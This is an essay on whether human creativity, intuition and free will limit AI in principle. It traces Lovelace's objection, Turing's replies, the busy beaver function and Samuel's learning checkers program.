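# Whether human creativity, intuition and free will set a limit in principle on artificial intelligence

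## What it would mean for AI to have a limit in principle

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer programs for tasks on which people use their minds, such as translating a letter, playing chess or proving a theorem. Many people have thought that such programs must fall short somewhere, because people have creativity, intuition and free will while a machine only carries out instructions. Ada Lovelace wrote an early version of this argument in 1843, in a note on a calculating engine that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. Logicians, philosophers and programmers have debated it ever since.

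Much of the debate has failed to address the claims in dispute because "a machine cannot do that" can mean several things. It can refer to the machines that exist at the time or to all possible machines. It can also be about a machine's output, its internal processes, or who deserves credit for the output. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may have no bearing on another.

### Limits in principle and limits of present machines

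A limit in principle is one that no program could overcome, however much computing power, data or engineering went into it. A limit of present machines lasts only until somebody builds a better machine or has a better idea. The British mathematician Alan Turing asked about the first kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He meant imaginable computers, not the ones then available.

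One function from the theory of computing illustrates both kinds. It concerns Turing machines, which are minimal computers with a long tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a short table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule fixes what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some of these machines eventually halt and others run forever. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. This number, S(n), has a definite value for every n, but no program can compute it for every n.

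To see why, suppose some program could compute S for any number of states. Then anybody could find out whether a given machine ever halts by computing S for its number of states and running it for that many steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would. But an argument that goes back to Turing's work in the 1930s shows that no program can do this for all machines. Imagine a program H that always predicts correctly whether a program halts. Somebody could then write a program G that runs H on G's own text and does the opposite, looping forever if H predicts "halts" and stopping at once if H predicts "runs forever". H would be wrong about G, so H cannot exist. The argument does not depend on speed or memory, so faster computers would not remove the limit.

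The value of S(5) has now been proved, though it too once looked out of reach. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), mistook a limit of his time for a permanent one and predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the record. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof. It came from an online collaboration, most of whose contributors have no academic post. They narrowed the problem to 181,385,789 machines, and in 2024 one member released a proof that settles whether each machine halts. The proof is written in Coq, a program that checks every step mechanically.

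The two results do not conflict, since the first concerns an infinite family of questions and the second only one of them. For any single question, some program prints the right answer, even if nobody can tell which program that is. Similarly, a machine can produce any single melody or poem by playing back a recording. A claim that AI has a limit in principle must therefore be about a general ability, such as coming up with good melodies that nobody gave the machine.

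### What "it only follows its program" leaves open

Claims that AI has a limit in principle usually start from the premise that a computer only follows its program, which is true but less informative than it sounds.

An algorithm, which logicians also call an effective method, is a procedure such as long multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions that such a procedure must meet. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions and, if carried out without error, yield the result in a finite number of steps. A person must also be able, in principle, to carry it out with only paper and pencil, and doing so must require no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

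The last condition rules out intuition only in carrying out the steps. A clerk who multiplies by rote will write down the same number as a prodigy to whom the product simply occurs. The definition does not settle whether rote steps can also match what people reach by intuition in harder matters.

Turing described a digital computer as a machine built to do the work of a clerk who has a rule book, unlimited paper and no authority to deviate from the book. The clerk gets a new book for each new job. The machine's rule book is a list of instructions stored in memory alongside the data. Some instructions are conditional (if this position holds a zero, go to that instruction, otherwise continue), so the path through the list depends on the data and the results so far.

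Aُ description of a machine is itself data, so one machine can store a full description of another and imitate it step by step. A universal computer can imitate any other computing machine in this way, given enough memory and time. Babbage's mechanical engine would have been universal, and Turing concluded from this that whether a computer runs on electricity makes no theoretical difference. If one universal computer could do something with enough memory and time, they all could, so a claim that AI has a limit in principle has to hold for every computer, including designs nobody has thought of yet.

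A learning system is a program whose behaviour depends on experience or data as well as on what its programmers wrote. Turing saw that this can look paradoxical, because if fixed rules describe how a machine will react to any history, it is unclear how learning could change its rules. He answered that the fixed rules govern how the machine learns, while the rules that change are more modest and temporary. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which laws come and go. In a present-day neural network, the fixed rules are a procedure that makes small adjustments to a very large collection of numbers whenever the output misses its target. Those numbers, which no programmer chose, then determine most of what the system does.

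A learning system follows its program as strictly as a pocket calculator does, but that doesn't tell us what the program will do. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from the replies they had seen. Those observers lacked the program, but having it may not help much either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with five states and ten rules that runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into an endless loop. They also cite a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's 1742 conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is false. That machine's fifty rules can be read in a few minutes, but knowing whether it halts requires settling the conjecture.

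These examples show only that a machine can follow rules without its makers knowing in advance what it will produce. That doesn't make the machine creative, since the fall of a die is unforeseeable too.

### Creativity, intuition and free will

The three alleged barriers differ in kind, although writers often slide from one to another.

Of the three, creativity has the most visible products. Psychologists usually define it as making things that are new and valuable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), and the thing need only be new to its maker. Newton's invention of calculus was therefore creative even if Leibniz invented it first. Many philosophers think the definition leaves something out, usually about how the thing came to be.

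Intuition is a judgment that a person reaches without conscious reasoning, such as a mathematician's sense that a statement must be true or a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse. Mathematical intuition has led to an argument based on Gödel's theorem about what formal systems can prove, while practical intuition has led to a separate argument about whether anyone could write expertise down as rules.

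Free will concerns where a choice comes from. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully determined it, and libertarians about free will hold that it cannot. Adding chance to a machine does not obviously give it free will. Turing noted that people sometimes credit a computer with free will when it has a random element, such as the throw of a die, but said he would not use the phrase himself.

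The argument that a machine cannot create because it has no free choice, and so nothing it makes is really its own doing, needs support at each step. A machine without free will might still produce new and valuable work. Intuition and creativity are also separate, since a machine might make excellent snap judgments without ever making anything new.

### Results, process and credit

The claim that creativity, intuition or free will sets a limit on AI can be about results, process or credit. A claim about results is that no machine can produce certain things or perform certain tasks well. A claim about process is that machines do not produce things the way people do, whatever the result. A claim about credit is that the praise for a machine's product belongs to whoever built or instructed the machine, and none belongs to the machine itself. Producing something and deserving all the credit for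 it is called origination.

A single example would refute the claim that no machine could compose a new melody that listeners find beautiful. The composer David Cope wrote a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which has composed pieces in the styles of various known composers and a full-length opera, and record labels have released some of its music. If one of its melodies is new and listeners find it beautiful, the claim is false.

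A machine that produces the same melody as a human composer does not thereby settle the claim about process. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whose 1949 lecture Turing quotes, would not grant that a machine equals a brain until it could compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". The music alone cannot show whether a machine met that condition. One would have to examine how the program works and also have some account of what happens in a human composer, which is harder.

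The claim about credit also survives, since someone can grant that the tune is lovely, and even that the program worked much as a composer works, and still hold that Cope deserves the credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes close to this view in its discussion of machine art. It says that programs may already meet several of the conditions philosophers have set for creativity, but that if anyone is responsible for the work, it still seems to be the programmers.

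People ordinarily fail to separate the three because the word "creative" combines them. *Creative products and creative processes*, a philosophical blog post from March 2025, describes someone who admires a sculpture as creative, then takes back the word on learning that wind and rain shaped it. The object has not changed, so their first judgment must have included an assumption about how it was made. Some philosophers go further and require an agent who made the thing on purpose. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) want to drop that requirement. They accept that generative AI is incapable of intentional agency, but argue that it still seems creative. Their opponents could agree with them on all the facts about these machines and still not call the machines creative.

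### The form the argument has to take

To get from a human gift to a limit on machines, an argument needs three steps:

1. People have some capacity X.
2. No computation can have X.
3. Some task requires X.

If all three steps hold, there is a task that people are able to perform and that no program ever will. The conclusion does not follow if any step fails. The steps need different kinds of evidence, so the report tests each one separately.

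The function S shows how an argument can have the second step but lack the first. Let X be the ability to find S(n) for every n. It is a theorem that no computation has this ability, but nobody has shown that people have it, and the decades of work on S(5) hardly suggest that they do. If people lack it too, this limit gives them no advantage over machines.

Jefferson's demand is weak at the third step. People feel grief, and we can assume for the sake of argument that no computation could. This would be an important difference between people and machines, but it would limit what machines can do only if some task required grief, and it is not obvious that writing a sad tune does.

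People usually assume the second step without argument. Turing listed things that people had told him no machine would ever do, among them falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He observed that they seldom supported these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else. Many of those failings came from small memories, as machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote. These people were repeating Brady's mistake of treating a temporary limit as a limit in principle.

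An argument can also fail, even if each step looks fine, because X changes its meaning between steps. Suppose X is creativity. If creativity means making new and valuable things, people plainly have it, and writing a good melody requires it. If it means making things by a free choice that no earlier cause determined, it is at least arguable that no computation has it. Together these claims seem to prove that no machine will write a good melody only because they use the word in two senses. With the first meaning throughout, Cope's program is evidence against the claim that no computation is creative. With the second, somebody would have to show that people make undetermined choices and that a good melody depends on one.

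## 1843 to 1951: Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

### What Lovelace wrote about the engine

In 1842 Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, published an account in French of Babbage's Analytical Engine. Lovelace translated it into English the next year and added seven notes, labelled A to G. Critics of AI still quote sentences from Note G.

The engine was to take its instructions from punched cards, an idea Babbage took from the Jacquard loom, where cards control the woven pattern. Some cards would set the operation, such as multiplication, and others would pick the columns of numbers for it to work on. In Note A of *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace suggested that because the operations were separate from the numbers, the engine might act on other things too. For example, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length or complexity, but people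 would first have to express the relations between pitched sounds as operations it could carry out.

Lovelace began Note G by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow analysis, meaning the mathematics of formulas, series and calculus, but it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Its job was to help people use what they already knew.

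Lovelace devotes the rest of the note to an example, calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that mathematicians need for many series. She derived an equation that relates each number to the ones before it. In her numbering, the first equation is −1/6 + B₁ = 0, so B₁ is 1/6. The next is −3/10 + 2B₁ + B₃ = 0, so B₃ is −1/30, and each later equation has one more term. She broke the work into 25 operations, some of which the engine would repeat, and found that 25 operation cards were enough for every number in the sequence. A person had to find the equation and plan the steps, but the engine could then calculate numbers that nobody had calculated before.

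Lovelace knew that the engine could give people results they didn't have. In Note F she mentioned a set of about 295 coefficients in the theory of the moon's motion. Rival hand calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them and disagreed even about the sign of fourteen, and she expected the engine to remove the errors of calculation. She also imagined people inventing a law for a series at random and setting the engine to work on it to produce numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she thought this would be little more than a philosophical amusement. She expected that recasting mathematics for the engine would also throw "new lights" on the subject and lead people to investigate it more deeply, an effect she called indirect and somewhat speculative.

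Lovelace's denial that the engine originates anything is therefore mainly a claim about credit. Her remark that it cannot anticipate truths goes further, because it says there is a kind of result the engine cannot produce. Both remarks are about one machine, and she does not argue in the notes that they hold for every machine anybody could build.

### How her remark became an objection

A century later, Lovelace's remark became part of a dispute about the first electronic computers. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, traces the dispute to the physicist Douglas Hartree, who wrote to *The Times* in November 1946 to object to the phrase "electronic brain". Hartree said these machines did precisely what their operators instructed and nothing else. In a 1949 book he quoted Lovelace in support, and he seems to have been the first twentieth-century computer pioneer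 to acknowledge her work.

Turing had already answered Hartree in a lecture in 1947. In his 1950 paper he named the argument "Lady Lovelace's objection" and listed it sixth of nine objections, which also included ones based on Gödel's theorem and on the lack of complete rules for human conduct. He quoted her statements that the engine could not originate anything and could do whatever we knew how to order it to do, but he left out her next sentence, which said it could not anticipate truths. His replies therefore deal with originality in general and never address her more testable claim that the engine could not get ahead of its users in mathematics.

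### Universality, novelty and surprise

Hartree had written that Lovelace's words did not rule out electronic equipment that could "think for itself" or learn, although the machines of her day did not seem to have that property. Turing agreed, and said that even Babbage's engine might have had it. The engine was universal, so with the right cards and enough memory and speed, it could have originated things if any later computer could.

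Turing showed that the limit Lovelace described cannot be peculiar to Babbage's design, but he gave no reason to think that any computer is free of it. He tried to give one in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk in May 1951. He argued that if a brain is a machine whose behaviour one could in principle calculate, then a computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain. He admitted that people could reasonably challenge this argument. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum physics makes such a calculation impossible even in theory. The computer would also need to be perhaps a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and nobody knew what program to give it.

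Another version of the objection is that a machine can "never do anything really new". Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that people can do only what their bodies and genes permit, and that it is hard to say whether this differs in kind from the way a program constrains a computer.

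This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an original idea must owe nothing to other people, because by that standard people don't originate anything either. But a critic can reply that a teacher leaves much more to the pupil than a programmer in 1950 left to the machine. Teaching Newton algebra did not require working out the calculus, whereas programming a machine to compute a table of logarithms required planning every step. Turing's comparison applies only to machines whose makers contribute about as much as a teacher does, and he still had to explain how anybody could build one.

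Turing thought the objection was stronger in the form that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because this could be checked. He said that machines often surprised him because he worked out what to expect in a hurried, slipshod way. He would assume, for instance, that the voltage was the same in two places, and by the time of the experiment he had forgotten the assumption.

Turing thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone. They assume that when a mind takes in a fact, it sees all the consequences at once. The assumption is often useful, but it is false, and it leads people to suppose that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". For example, Lovelace's equation for the Bernoulli numbers determines the hundredth number, but nobody can see its value by looking at the equation. Someone who dismisses a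 machine's result because it was "already in the program" would have to dismiss most of mathematics too, since a theorem is already in the axioms in the same sense.

Lovelace could have accepted all this, as her remarks on the moon show. Delacroix (2021) makes a similar complaint against Turing in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*. Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and Delacroix argues that surprising people is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything. A friend's original theorem may surprise no one because everyone expected it of her. A mother often cannot predict what her toddler will do next, but this alone does not make the toddler original.

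Delacroix calls surprises like the one about the voltage trivial, since they come from the observer's limited ability to store and process data. Non-trivial surprises make people revise how they understand something, but even these may come entirely from the observer. In a novel by Nabokov, the narrator sees a parallelogram of sky being unloaded from a van, and it turns out to be a dresser with a mirror. Neither the dresser nor the man carrying it was trying to be original. Delacroix thinks a surprise counts in a machine's favour only if the machine's effort at originality helped to produce it. That effort requires the ability to question the rules one has been given, and enough grasp of what other people expect to challenge their expectations and still make sense to them.

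She is right about surprise, since Turing's slipshod sums are evidence about Turing rather than the machine. Her own requirement, however, is about process, and her conclusion that Lovelace is still right applies to the machines of 2021, which she says were far from having the necessary powers of interpretation. Her argument doesn't show that no program could ever have them.

Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues had been harsher in 2001, calling Turing's answer "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Turing by pointing out that people originate something in nearly every conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. On this view, a conversational test already tests for origination. But this sense of "originate" is much weaker than Lovelace's. Language models now routinely write new sentences that suit the occasion,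 and people who agree about that still disagree about who deserves the credit.

### Jefferson's sonnet

Turing expected his critic to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from his own "creative mental act" and was no credit to the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when it comes from a man or a book. The book is an awkward example, because when a book surprises us we credit its author. Turing did not pursue the matter, saying that it led back to the argument from consciousness, which he had already dealt with.

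Turing took that argument from the June 1949 lecture in London where Jefferson had demanded a concerto composed out of felt emotion. Jefferson would have accepted a sonnet instead, but the machine had to "not only write it but know that it had written it". *The Times* reported the lecture the next day. Gonçalves recounts that in the following day's issue, Turing called the comparison a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

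Turing's serious answer to Jefferson was an imagined oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would be as good, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. He suggests "a winter's day", which would, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could sustain such a conversation "an easy contrivance", a phrase that better suits a machine that plays a recording of somebody reading a sonnet. If Jefferson still insisted on feeling the machine's thoughts himself, the same standard would leave him no way of knowing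 that other people think.

Turing's oral examination can distinguish understanding from recitation, at least in crude cases, because a recording can't answer questions. But it can't show that a sonnet came from emotion, as Jefferson required. Turing could only reply that we can't show this about other people either. Most of us give other people the benefit of the doubt partly because they are built as we are, which a machine is not.

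Jefferson's lecture may also have drawn Turing's attention to Descartes. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, examined Turing's copy of the lecture in the archive at King's College, Cambridge, and found a pencil line so heavy that it dented the next five pages. It marks a passage on Descartes, who held that a parrot repeats only what it has been taught, and that no machine could answer the sense of everything said in its presence. Descartes reasoned that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each particular action, so its stock of responses must run out. Abramson thinks this reasoning leads naturally to Lovelace's objection. It assumes that a machine cannot acquire new responses after it is built, and Turing spent the last part of his 1950 paper on a machine that could acquire them.

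### A machine that learns

Turing returned to Lovelace's objection with a comparison from nuclear physics. A person can put an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. A pile of uranium below the critical size behaves similarly, because a neutron entering it sets off a disturbance that dies out. In a pile above that size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", so that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in return. A few are supercritical, and one idea may lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

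If each idea leads on average to half an idea, one idea from outside produces two in all, counting itself. At an average of nine tenths the total is ten, and at one or more it has no bound. The comparison makes originality a matter of degree, whereas Lovelace's words suggest a difference in kind. Turing admitted that it was only a comparison, classing it among "recitations tending to produce belief". It also leaves out the quality of the ideas, so a program that printed worthless sentences forever would, in a sense, be supercritical.

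Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in his conversation test. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that speed sixty people might finish the program in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so that the starting program could be short.

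Turing didn't expect anyone to get the child program right the first time. The experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the program's structure as the hereditary material, the changes as mutations and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He thought it should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

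Part of the teaching would work by reward and punishment. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal makes it more likely to. Turing noted that this does not require the machine to feel anything. Teaching this way is also very slow, because the number of signals limits how much information they can convey. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the machine would also need an "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give it orders.

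The machine also learns rules in this way, and these change while the rules of learning stay fixed. Turing gave an example from logic. The rules of logic permit a great many steps at each point in a proof, but they don't determine which one to take. Further rules could guide the choice, such as not using a slower method when another has proved quicker. The teacher might supply some of these, and the machine might arrive at others by generalising from its experience. Turing wrote that such rules make the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", since both may reason soundly. Here he came nearest to addressing the sentence of Lovelace's that he had not quoted, because a machine that learned which steps tend to work would have at least the beginnings of a power to anticipate mathematical truths.

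Turing also thought it wise to give the machine a random element, because chance can help in a search. His example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52, 53 and so on, or draw numbers at random until one works. The only answer is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Searching in order is much faster in this case, taking 31 tries, whereas drawing at random from the 149 candidates, with repeats allowed, would take 149 tries on average.

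Random search is faster than orderly search when there are many answers and the orderly search has to cross a long empty stretch before it reaches one. Suppose that, of the 149 numbers, the ten from 190 to 199 were answers. Going up from 51 would take 140 tries to find one, while drawing at random would take about 15 on average and would not require keeping track of the numbers already tried. Turing believed that learning is like this. The machine is looking for a way of behaving that satisfies its teacher, and there are probably a great many, but nobody knows where they lie. He pointed out that evolution also has to search at random, because there is no way to record every combination of genes already tried.

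Randomness alone would not answer Lovelace's objection, because finding something by luck is not an achievement. But the search uses randomness only to generate candidates, then tests them and rejects the bad ones. The programmer has to know what would count as an answer, but does not need to know the answer itself.

### What we order and what we know how to order

In his 1951 talk, Turing based his reply on this gap between the order and its result. He accepted that Lovelace's statement described how people used computers at the time and how they would mainly use them for many years. A mathematician planned the whole procedure in advance, like a military operation, and was happiest when there was least doubt about what would happen. In those circumstances it was fair to say that the machine originated nothing. But this was because of how people used computers, and they could use them differently.

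Lovelace had written that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing thought it false that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order, a stronger claim that readers may take her to be making. A machine can certainly do only what we do order, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but we can give an order without knowing what we are doing or what will come of it. Turing compared this to putting a seed in the ground without understanding germination, where "the plant comes up whether one understands or not".

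Turing added that if a program led a machine to do something interesting which its makers had not anticipated, he would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something". The seed analogy does not quite support this conclusion. It shows that a person can cause a result without understanding it, which is enough to refute the "only" in the objection. It also gives a reason not to credit the gardener with the plant's design, but nobody credits the plant with it either. Similarly, the machine may not deserve any credit even if its makers do not deserve all of it. The words "inclined to say" suggest Turing knew that he was partly choosing how to describe what the machine did.

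The learning machine strengthens Turing's case, because its teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, takes it to be Turing's real answer to Lovelace. In 2011 he spelled out the condition he thinks lies behind it, which is that a computer can think only if its behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who has its program. Otherwise a trick would be enough. Abramson imagines a composer who writes a program to produce symphonies she composed years earlier, and who dies without telling anyone how it works. The music surprises everyone, but the machine originated none of it. Turing said in another 1951 lecture that arranging a machine's experiences to build up a structure planned beforehand would be cheating, almost like "having a man inside the machine". *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) uses this remark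 to argue that Lovelace's objection still applies to machines whose makers have programmed their answers in advance.

Abramson's reading deals with Delacroix's complaint about the voltage, since ignorance that comes from haste no longer counts. Its own difficulty is that dull programs can be unpredictable too. Anyone with a program, its data and enough time can run a copy and see what it does, so "unpredictable" has to mean that there is no shortcut. Turing's work of the 1930s showed that no general shortcut exists for all programs. The small machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false is unpredictable in this sense, and nobody thinks it creative. Abramson can accept this, since he treats unpredictability only as a necessary condition for a machine to think.

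### Which part of Lovelace's claim survives

Lovelace's statement holds for programs whose programmer worked out the whole procedure beforehand, like the cards for the Bernoulli numbers. The programmer also deserves the credit for what these programs produce, however surprising the output. Abramson's dead composer, for example, deserves all the praise for her symphonies. Learning would not change this if the teacher had merely led the machine by small steps to an answer already chosen.

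Lovelace's objection does not set a limit in principle on artificial intelligence. To get such a limit from Note G, a critic has to add the word "only" to her text and then assume that whoever gives an order knows what it will bring about. Lovelace did not make this assumption, and Turing showed that it is false.

Credit is harder to assign when a machine has really learned. The teacher chose the rewards and judged the results, and so may deserve some of the credit, as a good schoolteacher does. The machine's share depends on how far it went beyond what the teacher could have told it, which varies from machine to machine.

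Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not anticipate truths still held in 1951 for every machine Turing could point to. He told his radio audience that there was as yet "nothing worth putting before a jury" on how to program a machine to think. He had taught a child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

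## 1959 to 1960: A checkers program that learned to beat its author

In 1951 Turing had no learning machine good enough to support his reply to Lovelace. Arthur Samuel of IBM built one in his spare time. He wrote his first working program for checkers (draughts in Britain) in 1952. By 1955 he had a version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. In his 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play the game better than the person who had programmed it.

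Checkers suited Samuel because its rules are simple, its goal is clear, and nobody knew a method that guaranteed a win or a draw. He estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries at three billion choices a second. The program therefore had to judge positions in unfinished games, as human players do.

### How the program chose a move

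The program first listed its legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own possible answers, building a branching tree of positions. The tree was normally three moves deep, counting each side's move separately. The program looked further when a capture was pending, because a position in the middle of an exchange is misleading about who is ahead. It had to stop at twenty moves because it ran out of memory.

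It then gave each position at the ends of the tree a score, which was a weighted sum of features:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Each feature compared the two sides in one respect, such as how many squares they could move to, and its weight set how much that comparison counted. The advantage in pieces counted most, with two kings worth three ordinary men.

The program had to assume that its opponent would choose the replies that left it with the lowest scores, so it couldn't just head for the position with the highest score. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of 20 and −7, while another allows replies that lead to 3 and 7. The opponent would answer the first move with the reply worth −7, so the program prefers the second move, which guarantees it at least 3. The program applied this procedure, called minimax, at every branch, working from the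 ends of the tree back to the current position.

Samuel usually allowed about thirty seconds a move. Scoring one position on sixteen features took 7.5 milliseconds, so the program could score at most 4,000 positions in that time. It needed a good scoring formula to make up for how few positions it could examine.

### Learning by remembering

The simpler of Samuel's two methods was rote learning. The program stored positions from its games, each with the score it had computed by looking ahead. If a three-move search later ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score, which was already based on three more moves of search. It could thus look six moves ahead with the computation needed for three, and it could store the new six-move score for use in later searches.

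Early attempts failed because the program could make move after move without finishing a game it was winning. With two kings against one, almost every position is a win, so almost every move scored equally well. Samuel gave the program what he called a sense of direction by slightly reducing a position's score for each move it lay in the future. The program then chose quicker wins and slower losses.

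With about 53,000 positions in memory, the program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance. It had improved little in the middle game, where positions seldom recur. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve its middle game significantly.

### Learning by correcting its own scores

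The other method changed the formula. After each exchange of moves, the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the new one. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was negative, the earlier score had been too high, and the features that had raised it probably had too much weight.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers and a simpler rule than Samuel's. Suppose the formula has only two features:

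score = (10 × advantage in pieces) + (6 × advantage in the centre)

The pieces are even and the program has two more men in the centre than its opponent, so the score is 0 + 12 = 12. A move later, the program looks ahead and finds that best play by both sides wins it one man but uses up its advantage in the centre. The resulting position scores 10 + 0 = 10, so delta is 10 − 12 = −2. Holding the centre was worth one man, or 10 points, slightly less than the 12 the formula gave it. If the program lowers the weight of the centre from 6 to 5, the earlier position also scores 10.

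Samuel's program made such corrections less directly. It kept a running record of how often each feature's contribution had the same sign as delta, and it set the weights from these records in powers of two. A feature whose record was three times as strong as another's received eight times the weight. If a record turned negative, the program reversed the feature's sign, so a former advantage now counted as a drawback.

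Samuel saw that this procedure looks circular, since one formula supplies both the score and the figure that corrects it. The later score is more trustworthy, however, because it rests on a search further into the game, where there is less left to judge. But a useless formula could also escape correction. If it merely counted the squares on the board, the score would never change and delta would always be zero. Samuel prevented this by fixing the weight on the advantage in pieces himself, which gave the program a real measure against which to adjust the other weights.

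The program did much of its learning by playing against a copy of itself, a method called self-play. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its formula after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same formula for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over its formula, so Alpha then had to improve on the formula that had just won. After Alpha had lost several games, usually three, the program reduced its leading weight to zero, in case a series of small corrections had led it into a dead end.

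### What the program achieved

Samuel reported that his program needed only 8 or 10 hours of machine time to learn to play checkers better than he could. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features thought to matter in the game. He did not specify the features' correct weights or even their signs, because he did not know them.

In a first series of 28 games, Alpha played extremely poorly for the first seven. Some fairly good amateurs who played it between games 15 and 21 agreed that it was "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. A second, steadier series ran to 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments. After 13 or 14 of those games, the program had detected that many features had started with the wrong sign.

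The program played unevenly. It never learned to open conventionally, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner. Beating Samuel was also a modest standard. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in 1963, that the machine beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period, but that Samuel was no expert and could win again after some instruction and practice.

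Still, the result bears directly on Lovelace's objection. A person cannot write down the judgments needed to play at a level above their own, but Samuel wrote a procedure for finding them.

### The limit set by Samuel's features

Every feature the program used came from a list Samuel had drawn up. The list held 38 features, not counting the advantage in pieces, and the formula used 16 at a time. After each move, the feature with the weakest record received a mark against it. At first, a feature with eight marks moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it. The program could therefore choose features, weight them and reverse their signs, but it could not invent new ones.

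This left the program a great deal of freedom. It could pick sixteen features from 38 in about 22 billion ways, even before setting their weights, so Samuel cannot have considered them one by one. Some features on the list were combinations, which recorded, for instance, whether a side was ahead in mobility and behind in the centre. After 42 games, one of these combinations had the largest learned weight, but Samuel had also supplied the rule for combining features.

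The formula still gave the same score to any two positions that matched on every feature in the list, whatever the weights were. Even if a master could see that one of them was lost because of a pattern missing from the list, practice could not teach the formula to tell them apart. The program could discover the difference only by searching far enough ahead for the consequences to show up in features it did have.

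Samuel knew that such patterns existed. He wrote that some concepts experts seemed to use had "eluded the writer's attempts at definition", so he could not program them. He would have liked the program to generate its own features, but "no satisfactory scheme for doing this" existed yet, which was a limit of the methods of 1959 rather than a limit in principle. The alternative he named was to start with a randomly connected network and shape it by reward and punishment. He thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off, since the networks people could then build were tiny compared with the nervous systems of animals. Decades later, networks that learned their own features played board games well.

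Samuel's program went beyond its author by finding weights that he could not have told it, so the credit for them is not wholly his. But it still judged positions using concepts he had imagined, and it deserves no credit for those.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, credited the checkers program with more than its author did. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He granted that the checkers program worked from a rigid set of factors, but wrote that people who had played against it found it original, both in its tactics and in how it weighted its strategy.

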